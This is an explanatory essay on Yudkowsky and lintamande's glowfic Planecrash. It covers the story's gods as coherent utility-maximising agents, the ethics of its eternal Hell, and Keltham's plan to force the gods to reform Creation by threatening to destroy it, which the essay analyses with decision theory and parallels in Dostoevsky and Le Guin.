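# Gods, Hell and ethics in lintamande and Yudkowsky's Planecrash

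## What is Planecrash, and what do its gods want?

*Planecrash*, also called *Project Lawful*, is a collaborative fantasy story by Eliezer Yudkowsky and a writer who uses the pseudonym lintamande. Yudkowsky, who writes here as Iarwain, has long argued that advanced AI is dangerous, and wrote the fan novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. The two began posting the story online in 2021 and had passed a million words by 2022. Readers estimate its full length at about 1.8 million words. The story follows a young man from a well-ordered world who lands in a much worse one, discovers that one of its afterlives is a Hell that tortures people forever, and sets out to close it even at the risk of destroying everything else.

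### Authors and form

The work is glowfic, a form of fiction in which several authors take turns writing forum posts, each for particular characters. Yudkowsky writes Keltham, the young man, and supplied his home world, dath ilan, a well-coordinated society that teaches children probability and decision theory (the study of how to choose well). The world's name is lower case because, according to the *Project Lawful* page on the fan encyclopedia TV Tropes, the local language doesn't give it the marker used for people's names. lintamande writes Carissa Sevar, the wizard who becomes Keltham's guide and lover, and most of the world around them. Other writers take smaller parts.

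That world is Golarion, which comes from the Pathfinder role-playing game. Glowfic Wiki's *Golarion*, a set of fan notes, credits lintamande and apprenticebard with adapting it extensively for glowfic. Because lintamande had already set many stories there, the gods had a history before Planecrash began. The credit on each post shows who is writing a god in a given scene.

A post also has a picture of the character and a tagline, and sometimes the picture is the whole post. A commenter on *i compiled a ebook of project lawful for ebook readers* recommends the edition that keeps them.

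Nearly everything is told from some character's point of view, which limits how far a reader can trust any statement about the gods. A line about Asmodeus may be doctrine recited by a student, a legend from a library book or a god's own thought. Many of the plainest descriptions come from the fan notes, which cover all the glowfic set in this version of Golarion, and any one story may differ from them.

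### The plot in outline

The ending comes up from here on, so anyone who means to read the story first should stop.

Keltham comes from dath ilan, a world with no magic and no known afterlife. He dies in a plane crash and wakes near the Worldwound, a region where armies hold back an invasion of demons. Carissa is serving there with the army of Cheliax, a country whose rulers govern on behalf of the god Asmodeus and of Hell. Keltham sees a chance to get rich by teaching what he knows, from formal logic to industrial chemistry. He also wants about two dozen wives and 144 children, to prove to his old civilisation that it undervalued selfish people like him.

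Cheliax gives him students and a research programme, Project Lawful. The staff hide from him the country's torture, its policing of thoughts and even the meaning of the word "Evil". According to TV Tropes, he learns the truth only at the end of the sixth thread, *what the truth can destroy*. He leaves for Osirion, a rival country, and begins to plan. By the end, Keltham, Carissa and a student named Pilar Pineda have all become gods, and the older gods have agreed to shut Hell down.

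Keltham had failed to understand where people go when they die. The goddess Pharasma sorts the dead of her whole universe, which the story calls Creation, into nine destinations along two scales, from Good to Evil and from Lawful to Chaotic. Good people go to Heaven if they were Lawful, Elysium if they were Chaotic, and Nirvana if they were neither. Evil people go to Hell if Lawful, the Abyss if Chaotic, and Abaddon if neither. Those who were neither Good nor Evil go to Axis if Lawful, the Maelstrom if Chaotic, and the Boneyard if neither.

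Hell turns some of its dead into devils after centuries of torture. The Abyss turns people into demons, and in Abaddon something eats their souls and they cease to exist. Capitalized Evil is Pharasma's category and need not match a reader's own. In the setting notes, for example, abortion counts as Evil, and Hell encourages casual sex in Cheliax to bring about more abortions.

### Utility functions and coherent agents

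The gods in lintamande and Yudkowsky's Planecrash have tempers and grudges, as people do, but the story also treats them as mathematical objects with utility functions. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. Faced with a gamble, the agent multiplies each outcome's number by its probability, adds up the results, and picks the action with the highest total. In symbols, the expected utility of an action *a* is the sum of p(o | a) × U(o) over all outcomes *o*. Doubling every number changes none of the agent's choices, because only relative sizes matter, but multiplying every number by minus one reverses all its preferences.

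A coherent agent's choices do not work against one another, so a single utility function can describe them all. Suppose someone will pay a coin to swap an apple for a pear, another to swap the pear for a plum, and another to swap the plum for an apple. After three trades, they are back to having an apple but have three fewer coins. Humans make inconsistent choices like these, while the story's gods are much closer to being coherent.

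*the meeting of their minds*, a late thread in which Keltham and Carissa read each other's thoughts after magic has raised their intelligence far beyond the human range, explains why such an agent's values would stay fixed. An agent that rewrites its utility function will afterwards choose whatever scores best by the new one. But it has to decide whether to make the change using the old function, and by that measure its later choices can at best tie with the ones it would have made anyway. They tie only if the two functions agree in every situation that could arise. Suppose the agent is 99 per cent sure that the rewrite will make no difference, and that in the remaining case it leads to something the agent now rates 50 points worse. The rewrite then lowers the expected score by half a point, with no possible gain to offset the loss.

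A driver in a game of chicken might throw away the steering wheel to make swerving impossible. Keltham argues that a coherent agent has no need to restrict its own choices like this, because if it would gain from predictably doing something, it can simply do it predictably.

He knows he was never such an agent himself. The thought of destroying Creation hurt him, and since the plan would go ahead either way, he had a motive to dull the pain. But if destruction hurt him less, he would be ready for it in more circumstances, including the unlikely ones in which Creation is not what it seemed. He chose not to dull the pain, partly because of how Pharasma would regard any tampering.

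According to the thread, a coherent being "almost never" changes its utility function. The "almost" is needed because the argument holds only if a change of values matters solely through the choices that follow from it. That would not be true if an outsider rewarded beings for wanting different things, whatever they then did.

Carissa conjectures that gods are, roughly, minds that can improve themselves without changing what they care about. This is a character's guess, but it fits how the gods behave. A mortal who becomes cleverer may end up wanting something else, and Carissa weighs that danger for each of the dath ilani mental techniques she must learn quickly in the same thread. She regards each one as replacing a bit of her soul with something that has alien priorities, and she would rather build her own methods from scratch.

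A god's values are fixed, but it will drop a policy it likes if someone offers it enough of something it likes more.

### Asmodeus

Asmodeus wants tyranny, slavery and a world where everyone has an owner. He is also the god of contracts, and his devils always honour the exact words of what they sign and nothing beyond them. In Cheliax, people who expect to go to Hell anyway commonly sell their souls to particular devils. Most researchers on Project Lawful do so under coercion, in exchange for a permanent magical sense called Arcane Sight.

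He strongly disapproves of mortals having acquired free will, and making a devil includes removing it. Carissa, a believer, looks forward to losing hers. When she first reads Keltham's mind, she finds his thoughts far more orderly than any she has encountered, takes this for a glimpse of having less free will, and becomes impatient for Hell. But that order comes from his schooling in dath ilan, which Keltham later describes as an effort to let children become themselves, so her interpretation is almost the opposite of the truth.

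A smaller episode shows how a god with such aims bargains. The temple schools of Cheliax had been singling out children who showed fondness for other children and forcing them to do Evil deeds until the feeling went away. Hell then told the schools to stop. According to a footnote in Glowfic Wiki's *planecrash*, this was part of a bargain between Asmodeus and Milani, a Good goddess, to reduce the number of souls sent to Hell. Nothing suggests that Asmodeus had softened, so presumably Milani gave him something he valued more.

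After Carissa breaks with Asmodeus, she criticises him by his own standards. She thinks she would owe service to a creator who had made her on condition that she serve. Asmodeus never made such a deal with her, so she believes he has no claim to her loyalty.

### Pharasma, Nethys and Abadar

Pharasma runs the system that sorts souls into afterlives. In the shared setting, each dead person gets a trial before a spirit called a psychopomp, unless they have sold their soul or otherwise disposed of it. Nirvana sends an advocate to every trial to argue that even very wicked people deserve paradise. Other afterlives send one if they think they can win or, on the Chaotic side, if anyone wants to. The procedure allows some mercy but still sends many people to Hell. Keltham's quarrel is therefore ultimately more with Pharasma than with Asmodeus.

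The published game gives her more of an inner life. In *The Windsong Testaments*, by Pathfinder's creative director James Jacobs, she expects to be the next to last to die when the universe ends. Her final fear is that she will leave no survivor and the cycle of universes will stop. *Planecrash* does not adopt these myths as fact. Keltham finds the *Testaments* in an Osirian library, among many other books that contradict one another.

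Nethys is the god of knowledge, magic and destruction. Accounts in the same library disagree about whether he was ever mortal. In one, he performed a ritual that let him see everything in the universe, which made him a god, broke him into trillions of pieces and drove him mad. In another, he is mad because anyone who seeks omniscience joins him. The story does establish that he sees alternate versions of events, including other ways that Keltham's arrival might go.

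Nethys is also aware of what the story calls the Things That Make You More Real When They Look At You, which Glowfic Wiki identifies as the readers. He orders a character named Caylean to think a thought that such beings would enjoy, but only if events have followed one of four scenarios that Nethys prefers. The readers then look at that version of events, and their attention makes it more real, which raises the chance of anyone finding themselves in a world he likes. The scene is a joke about fan fiction, but it also shows that Nethys will use even the readers to get what he wants.

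Abadar wants people to trade fairly. In the published rules, which Archives of Nethys reproduces, he is a god of cities, law, merchants and wealth who asks his followers to bring civilisation to the frontiers and forbids them to steal. In the glowfic, he is a more abstract figure, the god of creating value through exchange, and he considers a trade fair when it splits the gains evenly, so far as both parties can estimate them. His priests have few other loyalties, and countries trust them to arbitrate international disputes.

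Abadar makes Keltham a cleric early on, which is unsurprising because Keltham's whole plan is to get rich through deals that leave the other side better off. Osirion, where Keltham goes after Cheliax, is the country closest to Abadar, and this shows in small ways. Its people have found Ione Sala, one of Keltham's former students, and tell him she is willing to sell them what she knows. When he asks why nobody trades with other planets, they answer that it would be wonderful if they could find planets that wanted to.

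### Gods who were once people, and one turned inside out

Iomedae was once a mortal crusader. Her followers know her as the Lawful Good goddess of triage and tradeoffs, or of destroying the Evil afterlives. When she became a god, she made it a priority to be impartial, so that she would be the same god even if she had been born in another country or as another species. She no longer loves her old friends more than anyone else, and all of them are pained or bitter about it to some degree.

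Cayden Cailean, a Chaotic Good god, is more approachable. Pilar, a sincere servant of Asmodeus, discovers that she has powers from Cayden and resents it. She eventually travels to Elysium and punches him in the face. He says he knows how annoying he is, and that he keeps a human body partly so that people like her have something to hit. He also tells her that she was flawed as a servant of Evil because her selfish side liked being nice and having friends.

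Irori became a god by perfecting himself, without the Starstone, the artefact through which others have ascended. He cares about people who perfect themselves in their own way, and Carissa becomes his cleric almost by accident.

If gods keep the values they ascend with, the moment of ascent matters a great deal. Keltham plans to have his reluctance to kill anyone fully in mind when he touches the Starstone, in case his thoughts at that moment shape the god he becomes, though he does not know whether they will.

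Zon-Kuthon is a god whose values changed completely. He was Dou-Bral, a god of beauty, love and the arts, until he went into the Dark Tapestry, the void between the stars, and came back as a god of mutilation and misery. He attacked his sister and tortured his father. In the story's terms, something inverted his utility function (the multiplication by minus one described above), so he loves everything Dou-Bral hated and hates everything Dou-Bral loved. TV Tropes leaves open whether he is the same god or a replacement. According to the argument about coherent agents, Dou-Bral would never have chosen this change, and Keltham thinks of whatever flipped him as a separate danger to Creation.

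### What holds the gods back

One reason these powerful gods do not get their way quickly is that they can hardly talk to anyone. A god speaks clearly only about matters close to its nature. When Irori tells a woman named Derrina plainly what a group of gamblers is doing, she concludes from the clarity alone that their pursuit must be enough like his to be worth a day of her time. He later wants to tell Carissa that he is proud of her and sorry for having meddled, but the apology runs against his domain. According to the narration, the message will come across badly although he is "TRYING REALLY HARD TO CONVEY IT ANYWAYS". According to Glowfic Wiki, Abadar has done a moderately bad job of explaining himself to mortals.

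Gods also use up resources when they talk or act. A miracle that saves a hundred thousand people takes resources that could have achieved something nearly as valuable elsewhere. Iomedae's country, Lastwall, therefore holds a failure analysis after every vision she sends, to find out whether its people could have worked the matter out without her. By the same reasoning, forcing an Evil god to use a miracle against you is a kindness. Supporting priests takes resources too. Spells come in nine circles, and only six gods can support a priest of the ninth, generally one each.

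Mortals are hard for gods to read. A Lawful god can show another god something like its source code, so that the other can verify, almost as a proof, that it never lies. Chaotic gods may be just as honest, but no other god can check. Mortals cannot show anyone how their minds work, and few know it themselves. Keltham is harder to read than most because he comes from outside Creation, and the gods, except perhaps Nethys, do not understand what he is. He worries that Pharasma, inspecting a mind as muddled as his used to be, might see a bluff he never intended.

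Prophecy used to make up for some of these difficulties. In the shared setting, Milani led a group of Chaotic Good gods who murdered Aroden, a god who had once been human, because they realised that his death would destroy prophecy and free mortals from the gods' quiet steering. Very few beings in the setting know this. Without prophecy, the gods' old obligations took far more effort, especially guarding Rovagug, a world-eating monster imprisoned inside Golarion. Several gods responded by securing countries on Golarion to do the work for them.

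The imprisonment of Rovagug is also the best example of how gods with opposed values coexist. In the history Keltham reads, Sarenrae, a Good goddess, allied with other gods, including Pharasma, Abadar and Asmodeus, and Asmodeus locked the prison with a key Abadar had made. All of them preferred that a world exist. That preference underlies a wider bargain among the gods who could destroy Creation, and treaties limit what any of them may do on Golarion.

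Open war between gods is a poor alternative, because a god can divide itself into pieces and spread them across space, and an enemy has to destroy every piece to kill it. A scattered god is weaker and less intelligent, however. The gods do not welcome newcomers. Achaekek, a godlike being whom no mortal can harm, kills anyone who deliberately tries to ascend through the Starstone, and a new god whom nobody defends will not last long.

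### Departures from Pathfinder

Only some of this comes from Pathfinder as published. The game's publisher leaves Aroden's death a mystery and has Iomedae ascend at thirty. In the glowfic version she ascends at sixty, after spending the extra decades in politics and war. The adapters also dropped or weakened spells that would have transformed the economy. Their devils have no gender, so their Hell oppresses people by every kind of rank except gender.

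The most important change is that people in this Golarion generally remain themselves in the afterlife, and the Good afterlives usually alter a personality only with informed consent. lintamande explains in the setting notes that every afterlife otherwise struck her as an ongoing atrocity, and that she is "honestly more interested in stories where Good is Good". Heaven, Nirvana and Elysium are therefore places a reader might want to go, and the people there very much want to get everyone else out of Hell but have not managed it.

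## What is wrong with Hell, and could ending it justify destroying the world?

Keltham and Carissa agree that Hell has to end but disagree about how much anyone may risk to end it. They argue about this in *the meeting of their minds*, where each can read the other's thoughts.

### Who goes to Hell, and how

Carissa estimates that about one person in ten goes to Hell, and she thinks most of them did things that nearly anyone would call wrong. She says that armies in Golarion, including those of countries that Hell does not run, cross enemy farmland, take all the food, leave the farmers to starve, and rape, enslave and kill as they go. The soldiers are ordinary people, and she thinks the worst half of them go to Hell. By the best estimate she could find, about one person in ten through history has owned slaves. Her own family owns some, and Project Lawful owned the staff who looked after Keltham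 in his first days at its villa, though nobody told him they were slaves.

Hell turns some of its dead into paving stones instead of devils. Keltham believes the stones are people who have forgotten their names and whatever harm they did but are still in pain. Carissa thinks it possible but unlikely that the stones feel nothing and that Asmodeus hides this because the sight of them is useful to him.

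Keltham's picture of the damned comes from his students, who were about his own age. Their teachers had made them cast acid spells at classmates, and later at prisoners and orphans. Their superiors then dragged them into a banquet hall and told them to sell their souls, an act that counts as Evil. The students had grown up believing that anyone who refused would die at once and suffer more in Hell. Mind-readers were checking them for disloyalty, so even thinking about the choice was dangerous. One of them, Peranza, sold her soul and went to Hell. Another, Ione Sala, escaped damnation only because Nethys had made her his oracle. After leaving Cheliax she atoned and became Neutral, then almost immediately drifted to Good. To Keltham, this shows that Pharasma's verdict would have had little to do with her character.

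Some routes to Hell involve no real choice. Priests of Asmodeus have a spell called Malediction that damns its victim, and Keltham knows of one who used it on children. Keltham also worked out that Cheliax backs its currency with souls, so anyone who spends money there is trading in souls, but he is not sure how much of the country's near-universal damnation this explains. Pharasma's system counts suicide as murder. Children who die grow up wild in the Boneyard, and some go on to Hell, including some who choose it at the gates of Abaddon.

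Carissa is less troubled by these cases. She accepts that Asmodeus looks for places where Pharasma's idea of Evil differs from a human one, and builds Cheliax around them. But she thinks Cheliax mostly makes people evil in the ordinary sense, and that Keltham's students were too young. They had not yet served at the Worldwound, where they would have read minds, reported defectors and punished those below them. Keltham grants that he may have landed somewhere unrepresentative, but answers that if Creation allows one Cheliax, all of it may end up like Cheliax, since he doesn't think Asmodeus is less likely than Iomedae to remake the world.

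### Keltham's case

Keltham would object to Hell even if it held only soldiers and slave owners, because their punishment is endless and whatever they did in life was finite. He thinks that even someone angry enough to hurt an enemy for no benefit would want to stop once the enemy had forgotten the crime. He guesses that evolution would not have given people a taste for unlimited punishment, but admits that he has been wrong in this direction before.

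Keltham also doubts that the damned understood what they were doing. Since magic raised his intelligence, he has been unable to see Golarion's wrongdoers as anything but bigger Boneyard children. He reasons that people who damn themselves because they can't take their own future pain seriously probably can't grasp the pain they cause others. This argument fits a careless slave owner better than his students, who could see what was coming and had no way out. Carissa isn't sure that being confused stops anyone from deserving punishment. Keltham says that neither point decides the matter for him.

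Keltham puts more weight on consent. He sees Creation as a deal that makes nine people better off and one worse off, which is not voluntary because the tenth never agreed to it. Pharasma imposed it on people she thought could never threaten her, so in his view she has no right to object if he cancels it. He would call off a trade that ruined one person in a hundred, and Creation ruins one in ten. Dath ilan has an old parable about a city with a million happy people, a thousand forsaken and miserable children, and a vote carried by a huge majority. Its lesson is that a majority, however large, does not make something right.

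Keltham calls this a kind of veto, but he does not give one to every victim. If Hell held a single person, he says, perhaps that person should not be able to end all of Creation. He says he would refuse if one person in a hundred were miserable, but in the parable the share is about one in a thousand. He never says at what point below one in a hundred the victims lose their veto.

Another of Keltham's ideas could supply a figure. He describes minds for which the worst use of a piece of reality is far more bad than the best use is good, for example −100 against +1. He used to think it obvious that all humans were like this, and still thinks most are. If, for simplicity, every life is at one extreme or the other, a group of ten with one victim scores 9 − 100 = −91. With one victim in a hundred, the score is 99 − 100 = −1, and with one in a thousand it is 999 − 100 = 899. By these weights Creation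 is worse than nothing, but the city in the parable is well worth keeping. Anyone who also finds the city intolerable needs the argument from consent.

### Negative utilitarians, Ivan Karamazov and Omelas

In dath ilan's own fiction, people who reach Keltham's conclusion are villains. TV Tropes describes a common type who sets out to destroy the universe so that nobody will suffer again. These villains believe in negative utilitarianism, the view that preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness, or is all that matters. Philosophers know this implication as an objection to the view. R. N. Smart pointed out in *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), a reply to Karl Popper, that the view would oblige a ruler with a weapon that could kill everyone instantly and painlessly to use it.

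Keltham's position is milder than the view that only suffering counts, which implies that a painless end is better than any world that will contain some pain, however happy it is otherwise. He counts happy lives as a gain but gives torture more weight. He thinks dath ilan was right to defend itself against destruction, because it had prevented the worst things and its people were mostly happy.

The argument from consent has better-known precedents. In Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov* (1880), Ivan Karamazov asks his brother Alyosha whether he would agree to make all humanity happy if it meant torturing one small child to death. Alyosha says he would not. Ivan refuses to accept any final harmony that rests on such suffering, and says he is handing back his ticket to it. He also doesn't think a hell for the torturers would help, since the children have already suffered. In Ursula K. Le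 Guin's *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas* (1973), a city's happiness depends on one child living in misery in a locked room. Everyone knows about the child, and most people come to accept it, but a few leave and never return.

Ivan and the people who leave Omelas refuse over a single victim, a case in which Keltham hesitates. Omelas would also lose its happiness if anyone were kind to the child, whereas nobody's place in Heaven depends on someone else being in Hell, except insofar as the gods have bargained over the whole arrangement. But the biggest difference is how each refusal affects other people. Ivan hands back only his own ticket, and those who walk away from Omelas leave the city standing with the child still in it. Keltham would destroy the world for everyone, which would at least close Hell, but Carissa cannot forgive it.

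### Carissa's defence of existence

Carissa thinks that ceasing to exist is far worse than going to Hell. She would accept infinite suffering in exchange for being human, even briefly. She knows that not everyone feels this way, because Asmodia, another of the project's researchers, would rather not exist and has told her so. So Carissa also has an argument that does not require other people to share her preferences.

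She says Keltham may reject Pharasma's offer for himself, but destroying Creation would also reject it for everyone who is content with it. His argument that the damned never agreed to Hell also counts against his plan, because the people in Heaven, Nirvana and Elysium never agreed to lose their afterlives. If destruction ruins the people it happens to, his plan would ruin far more than one in a hundred.

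She proposes a lottery to show how much people value continuing to exist. Winners would get 10,000 gold pieces, enough to live in luxury without working again, and daemons would eat the losers' souls. She predicts that almost nobody would enter, except to save a sick child or rescue someone they loved from damnation, yet Keltham proposes to impose a similar gamble on everyone. She uses the lottery to argue against risking the world to make people richer. It is a weaker argument against risking the world to end Hell.

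Carissa also points out that slaves and prisoners generally want to live. Keltham replies that a slave with a guaranteed place in Elysium ought to prefer Elysium, and that a slave who doesn't might not really believe in it. He suspects that people in Golarion have evolved not to think about the afterlife, because those who took Hell seriously may have had fewer children. Carissa finds this implausible. She argues that most people who ever lived were farmers who had heard only vague legends about the gods, and that most of them could avoid having children only by staying celibate for life. Clear thinking also helped them plan their crops and judge when to flee, so she thinks it should have spread. In any case, she does not care how people came by their wishes, and says those people are "not Keltham's slave to dispose of as suits him".

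Keltham answers that nobody leaves every decision to the person it affects. Dath ilan stops young children from killing themselves, and lets people take serious risks once they have passed a test of whether they understand the risks. Carissa accepts a similar argument for Hell, because people who go there regret it. She does not expect people who choose Heaven to regret it, so she sees no excuse for overruling them. Keltham tentatively agrees to let individuals choose between Heaven and whatever lies outside Creation, as long as Heaven does not trick people into having their minds altered.

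### Would the destroyed people continue elsewhere?

Keltham can say this and still plan for the world's destruction partly because he doubts that it would end anyone's existence. He died in a plane crash and, from his own point of view, woke up in Golarion.

Keltham's explanation depends on realityfluid, the story's word for how real one world or person is relative to others. He starts from a version of quantum mechanics in which an experiment with two possible results leads to two worlds, one for each result. If one world has twice the weight of the other, the experimenter will end up in it two times out of three. After a thousand such experiments, some version of the experimenter has had the less likely result every time, but that version's weight is only (1/3)^1000. Keltham says that only these ratios mean anything, so nothing would change if everything became half as real at once. Likewise,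 if Carissa and her copies made up a third of everything, it wouldn't matter whether someone called that 12 units out of 36 or 1 out of 3.

He therefore thinks that becoming less real does not feel like anything. He also believes that reality is large enough to contain every possible version of a person. On his view, destroying Creation would move people's futures elsewhere, and he cares mainly about how good those futures would be.

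Carissa calls this average utilitarianism, because it measures how well a person's futures go on average and ignores how much of the person is left. She objects that you could raise that average either by making someone happy in every universe or by killing them in every universe where they are unusually sad, and she thinks these are extremely different. She would also be distressed to learn that someone murdered her in half the universes where she fell asleep, even though every surviving Carissa would wake up feeling fine. Keltham concedes that her preference is consistent, but he finds it strange to care so much, for one's own sake, about something nobody can detect from the inside.

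She then accepts Keltham's theory for the sake of argument, but says his plan would still fail the damned. He woke up in Golarion, she says, because the crash killed him in almost every dath ilan where it happened. If something had instead destroyed 99 per cent of dath ilans in an instant, he would have found himself in the remaining 1 per cent. The same would be true of people in Hell. There are nearby versions of Creation where Keltham never arrived, or the gods caught him, or he had a heart attack. If he destroys this one, the damned will mostly continue in "all the Hells that no one touched". If those Hells outweighed the places willing to rescue people by a thousand to one, a damned person would have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of noticing any improvement.

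Keltham replies that he could make the damned notice something before the destruction, such as a trumpet blast in every afterlife. Someone who remembers the blast cannot continue in a Hell where it never sounded. Carissa points out that they could continue in a Hell where it sounded and the destruction then failed. Keltham says such failures might be rare enough not to matter, just as he woke up in Golarion rather than in a world where the crash had been a hoax. But he has no solid plan for making a noise in the deeper parts of Hell. He hopes his preparations will cause a disturbance there, or that he can arrange one once he is a god. Without such a disturbance, Carissa's objection holds even on his own theory.

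The crash is also better evidence for Keltham than for her, because he remembers dying and carrying on. Anyone else can observe only that a copy of a dead man appeared in Golarion, and such a copy would remember carrying on even if almost everyone else who died stopped existing. Keltham worries that the two of them could therefore keep disagreeing however intelligent and honest they became.

They know little about what the other places would be like. Keltham expects powerful beings who don't care about people mostly won't bother to create any, which leaves the rescuing to those who do. Carissa asks why a kind rescuer would wait until after Hell had damaged someone. She would be angry with anyone who could have copied her at her best but chose "a traumatized shell instead". They start a list of experiments, such as reading the thoughts of a paving stone, or asking people in the better afterlives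 how much risk of something worse than Hell they would accept to leave.

### Comparing the plans

Carissa argues that Keltham should compare destroying Creation with the next best plan for ending Hell, which might be less likely to work but would spare the other afterlives. She does not expect to convince him that leaving Hell alone is better than destroying Creation. But if he thought destruction was much worse than he does now, he would accept a lower chance of success for a plan that destroyed less.

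Some invented numbers show how this works. Let Hell persisting score −100, and let Hell ending with the world intact score +50. Let the destruction of the world score −d, so that a larger d means a worse loss. Suppose a narrower plan has a 60 per cent chance of ending Hell and otherwise changes nothing. Its value is

0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × (−100) = 30 − 40 = −10.

Destroying the world is better than the narrower plan only if d is below 10, but it is better than doing nothing whenever d is below 100. If d is 50, Keltham should prefer the narrower plan to destruction, and destruction to doing nothing. The larger d is, the less reliable the narrower plan needs to be. At d = 40 it needs a 40 per cent chance of success to match destruction, and at d = 70 only 20 per cent. Keltham hopes the gods will give way before he destroys anything, but he makes himself decide as though they will refuse, so certain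 destruction is the right case to test.

The disagreement is therefore largely about d. If destroyed people wake up somewhere pleasant, d could be close to zero, or destruction could even be a gain. If they cease to exist, d is very large, and Carissa would presumably put it well above 100. Some risk could still be justified. With d at 300, a plan with a 60 per cent chance of ending Hell and a 40 per cent chance of destroying the world scores 30 − 120 = −90, slightly better than leaving Hell alone. Carissa thinks ending Hell would justify a substantial risk to the world, though she would rather spend decades looking for a safer way.

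They also disagree about the odds. Keltham thinks the gods might catch him during a long delay. He also thinks destroying Creation is much easier than destroying Hell alone, because Asmodeus has worked hard to make the centre of Hell impossible to destroy separately.

### Would a Creation without Hell be worth keeping?

The +50 in the example is a value Carissa might assign, and Keltham does not fully accept it. If Hell ended and nothing else changed, he might still prefer to destroy Creation. He fears that Pharasma would build another Hell and put Zon-Kuthon in charge, and he believes that the gods deliberately keep mortals poor and ignorant. Even Heaven might have to end, if it turns people without warning into lantern archons, small cheerful beings that he suspects are stupid and do not remember their past lives.

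Carissa says she hates him for this more than for the original plan. Someone who kills trillions of people after Hell has ended can't give Hell as the reason. She would gladly fight gods who hold mortals back, and even help assassinate them, but she would not risk the world to do it.

Keltham and Carissa both make concessions. Keltham might accept a world where people live in squalor for a few decades and then spend ages in moderately pleasant afterlives, as long as nobody is in agony. He also agrees that if a large majority of Creation's people think like Carissa, only Hell could justify destroying it, and even Hell might not. If a world had no Hell but its gods would not let people choose to leave, Carissa can imagine eventually forgiving someone who destroyed it for that reason.

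Keltham's standards rise again when he considers that Cheliax may be hiding children of his. He realises that he had been going along with Carissa partly because the people of Golarion felt like aliens to him, and perhaps not quite real, whereas his own children would be real. Carissa suggests making separate arrangements for them, and he agrees that he could send them to Elysium. But it seems wrong to him to rescue his own children and leave everyone else's in a world he would not accept for his own. He has not decided whether he would destroy Creation over that.

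## How does Keltham try to end Hell, and is his demand a threat?

Keltham plans to gain the power to destroy Creation, become a god, and then offer to spare it if the other gods improve it. He expects them to listen because he thinks they already have a similar arrangement with one another.

### The bargain that holds Creation together

Keltham sets out this theory in *the meeting of their minds*. The gods who imprisoned Rovagug could have left it loose, and they may still be able to let it out. He guesses that each of them helped on condition that Creation would always be better than nothing by that god's own values. Each would also get a fair share of the gains from keeping the world. Some of these gods might like a better world, but none would rather have no world. Keltham worries that Sarenrae may even prefer ten people in Hell and one healing in Nirvana to eleven people who never existed.

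The agreement may be closer to a tense treaty than a binding contract, since some Chaotic gods took part and nobody can verify their promises. Keltham isn't sure that anyone kept the world acceptable to Dou-Bral after he became Zon-Kuthon. Mortals got no say because they had no power to destroy anything. Keltham wants to get them a say by acquiring that power himself.

This is a character's guess, but one reader's summary of the whole plot states the main point as fact. According to the summary, the gods ignore anyone who merely threatens to destroy the world. They compromise only with someone who could destroy it and would honestly rather do so than leave it as it is, and they have ways of checking.

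### What makes something a threat

In the story's decision theory, a threat is an announced harm that the speaker would not prefer to carry out except to win a concession. Someone who announces what they would do anyway if the talks failed is only stating their BATNA, or "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". The table uses invented scores to show why the gods treat the two differently. The bluffer hates Hell as much as Keltham does but would hate the end of the world far more.

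| | Present state | Destruction | Reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keltham | −100 | 0 | 50 |
| Bluffer | −100 | −1,000 | 50 |
| The gods | 10 | −1,000 | 5 |

If the gods refuse Keltham, he destroys the world, because he values that outcome at 0 and the world as it is at −100. The gods therefore choose between 5 for reform and −1,000 for destruction, and they agree to reform. If they refuse the bluffer, he leaves the world alone, because he values it at −100 as it is and its destruction at −1,000, so the gods keep their 10.

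The bluffer could try binding himself to carry out his threat. But if he knows that the gods never give in to bluffers, he has no reason to try, because binding himself would get him −1,000 instead of −100. The same policy doesn't discourage Keltham, who gains 100 points by destroying the world even if nobody offers him a deal.

All this depends on the gods being able to tell someone like Keltham from a bluffer. Suppose they can't, and they assign a probability *q* that the person making the demand is like Keltham. Refusing is then worth 10(1 − *q*) − 1,000*q*, or 10 − 1,010*q*, which is more than the 5 they get from conceding only if *q* is below about 0.005. A one per cent chance of sincerity would be enough to make them concede on that occasion, which would give every bluffer a reason to make the same demand.

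Keltham applies the same test to Carissa. He plans to build an ark in Elysium, in case part of that plane survives the end of Creation, and to put her family on it. She is afraid that saving the few people he knows will make it easier for him to kill everyone else. She also thinks that anyone who decides a city is worth bombing should not get their own relatives out first. Keltham calls her suggestion that he leave her family behind "threatish", because she would be giving him a worse outcome than he could get on his own, in the hope of influencing him. He might agree to leave them behind to keep the peace, but he would not let that affect his decision.

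### The plan

Keltham's weapon is antimatter, which explodes on contact with ordinary matter. He knew from dath ilan's physics that antimatter must be possible. He realised that Wish spells, the most powerful magic available to mortals, could probably make enough to destroy large parts of a country. He kept the relevant physics from Cheliax. He also learned to mass-produce diamonds, which high-level spells use up.

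Keltham needs the bombs to reach the Starstone, which sits in a fortress full of defences. According to TV Tropes, the fortress can't withstand the bombs. Not even antimatter can hurt Achaekek, who kills would-be gods, so Keltham uses a blast to push him into the Starstone, which is fatal to gods on contact.

The version of the plan that Keltham shows Carissa also involves destroying the city of Absalom and releasing Rovagug, which would distract the gods and force Asmodeus to help defend the world. Once he is a god, Keltham would rig Creation for destruction, mainly targeting Pharasma's Seal and Spire in the Boneyard and as many of the material planes as he can. He would set off the charges from Golarion, where prophecy doesn't work. Lawful gods could then inspect his mind, and he could make binding deals with them to prevent them from using what they learned against him.

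Until then he depends on nobody taking him seriously. He hides his thoughts with magic as much as he can. Osirion already has a prediction market on whether he is trying to free Rovagug, and the gods can see it. Carissa thinks his best protection is that he is only a first-circle wizard, and everyone knows that first-circle wizards can't destroy the world.

Much of the killing would therefore come before the gods had heard any offer. Keltham regrets this, and says that if he could credibly show them in advance how everything would go, they could all go straight to the agreement and none of the killing would have to happen. But he cannot prove anything to them while he is mortal, and the violence is needed partly for him to become a god.

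### Why Keltham won't dull his distress

The gods' inspection also limits how Keltham can alter his own mind. Suppose his horror at killing everyone lowered his score for destruction from 0 to −150. He would then prefer the present state, at −100, and would be bluffing if he claimed to prefer destruction. If he used magic to remove the horror, his score for destruction would return to 0, and he could truthfully tell the gods that he preferred it. Any bluffer could do the same, so gods who want to discourage bluffing have to consider how someone acquired a preference as well as whether it is real.

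Keltham does not think he was planning to extort Pharasma by changing himself, but he fears that she might read his mind that way. She might find signs that his old self would have lost his nerve at the last moment, or that he believed, deep down, that she would give way to a harder version of himself, who would then never have to kill anyone. In either case, she might treat the new Keltham as a tool that the old one had made for extortion, and refuse to deal. His attempt to spare himself pain could then get everyone killed, so he leaves his feelings as they are.

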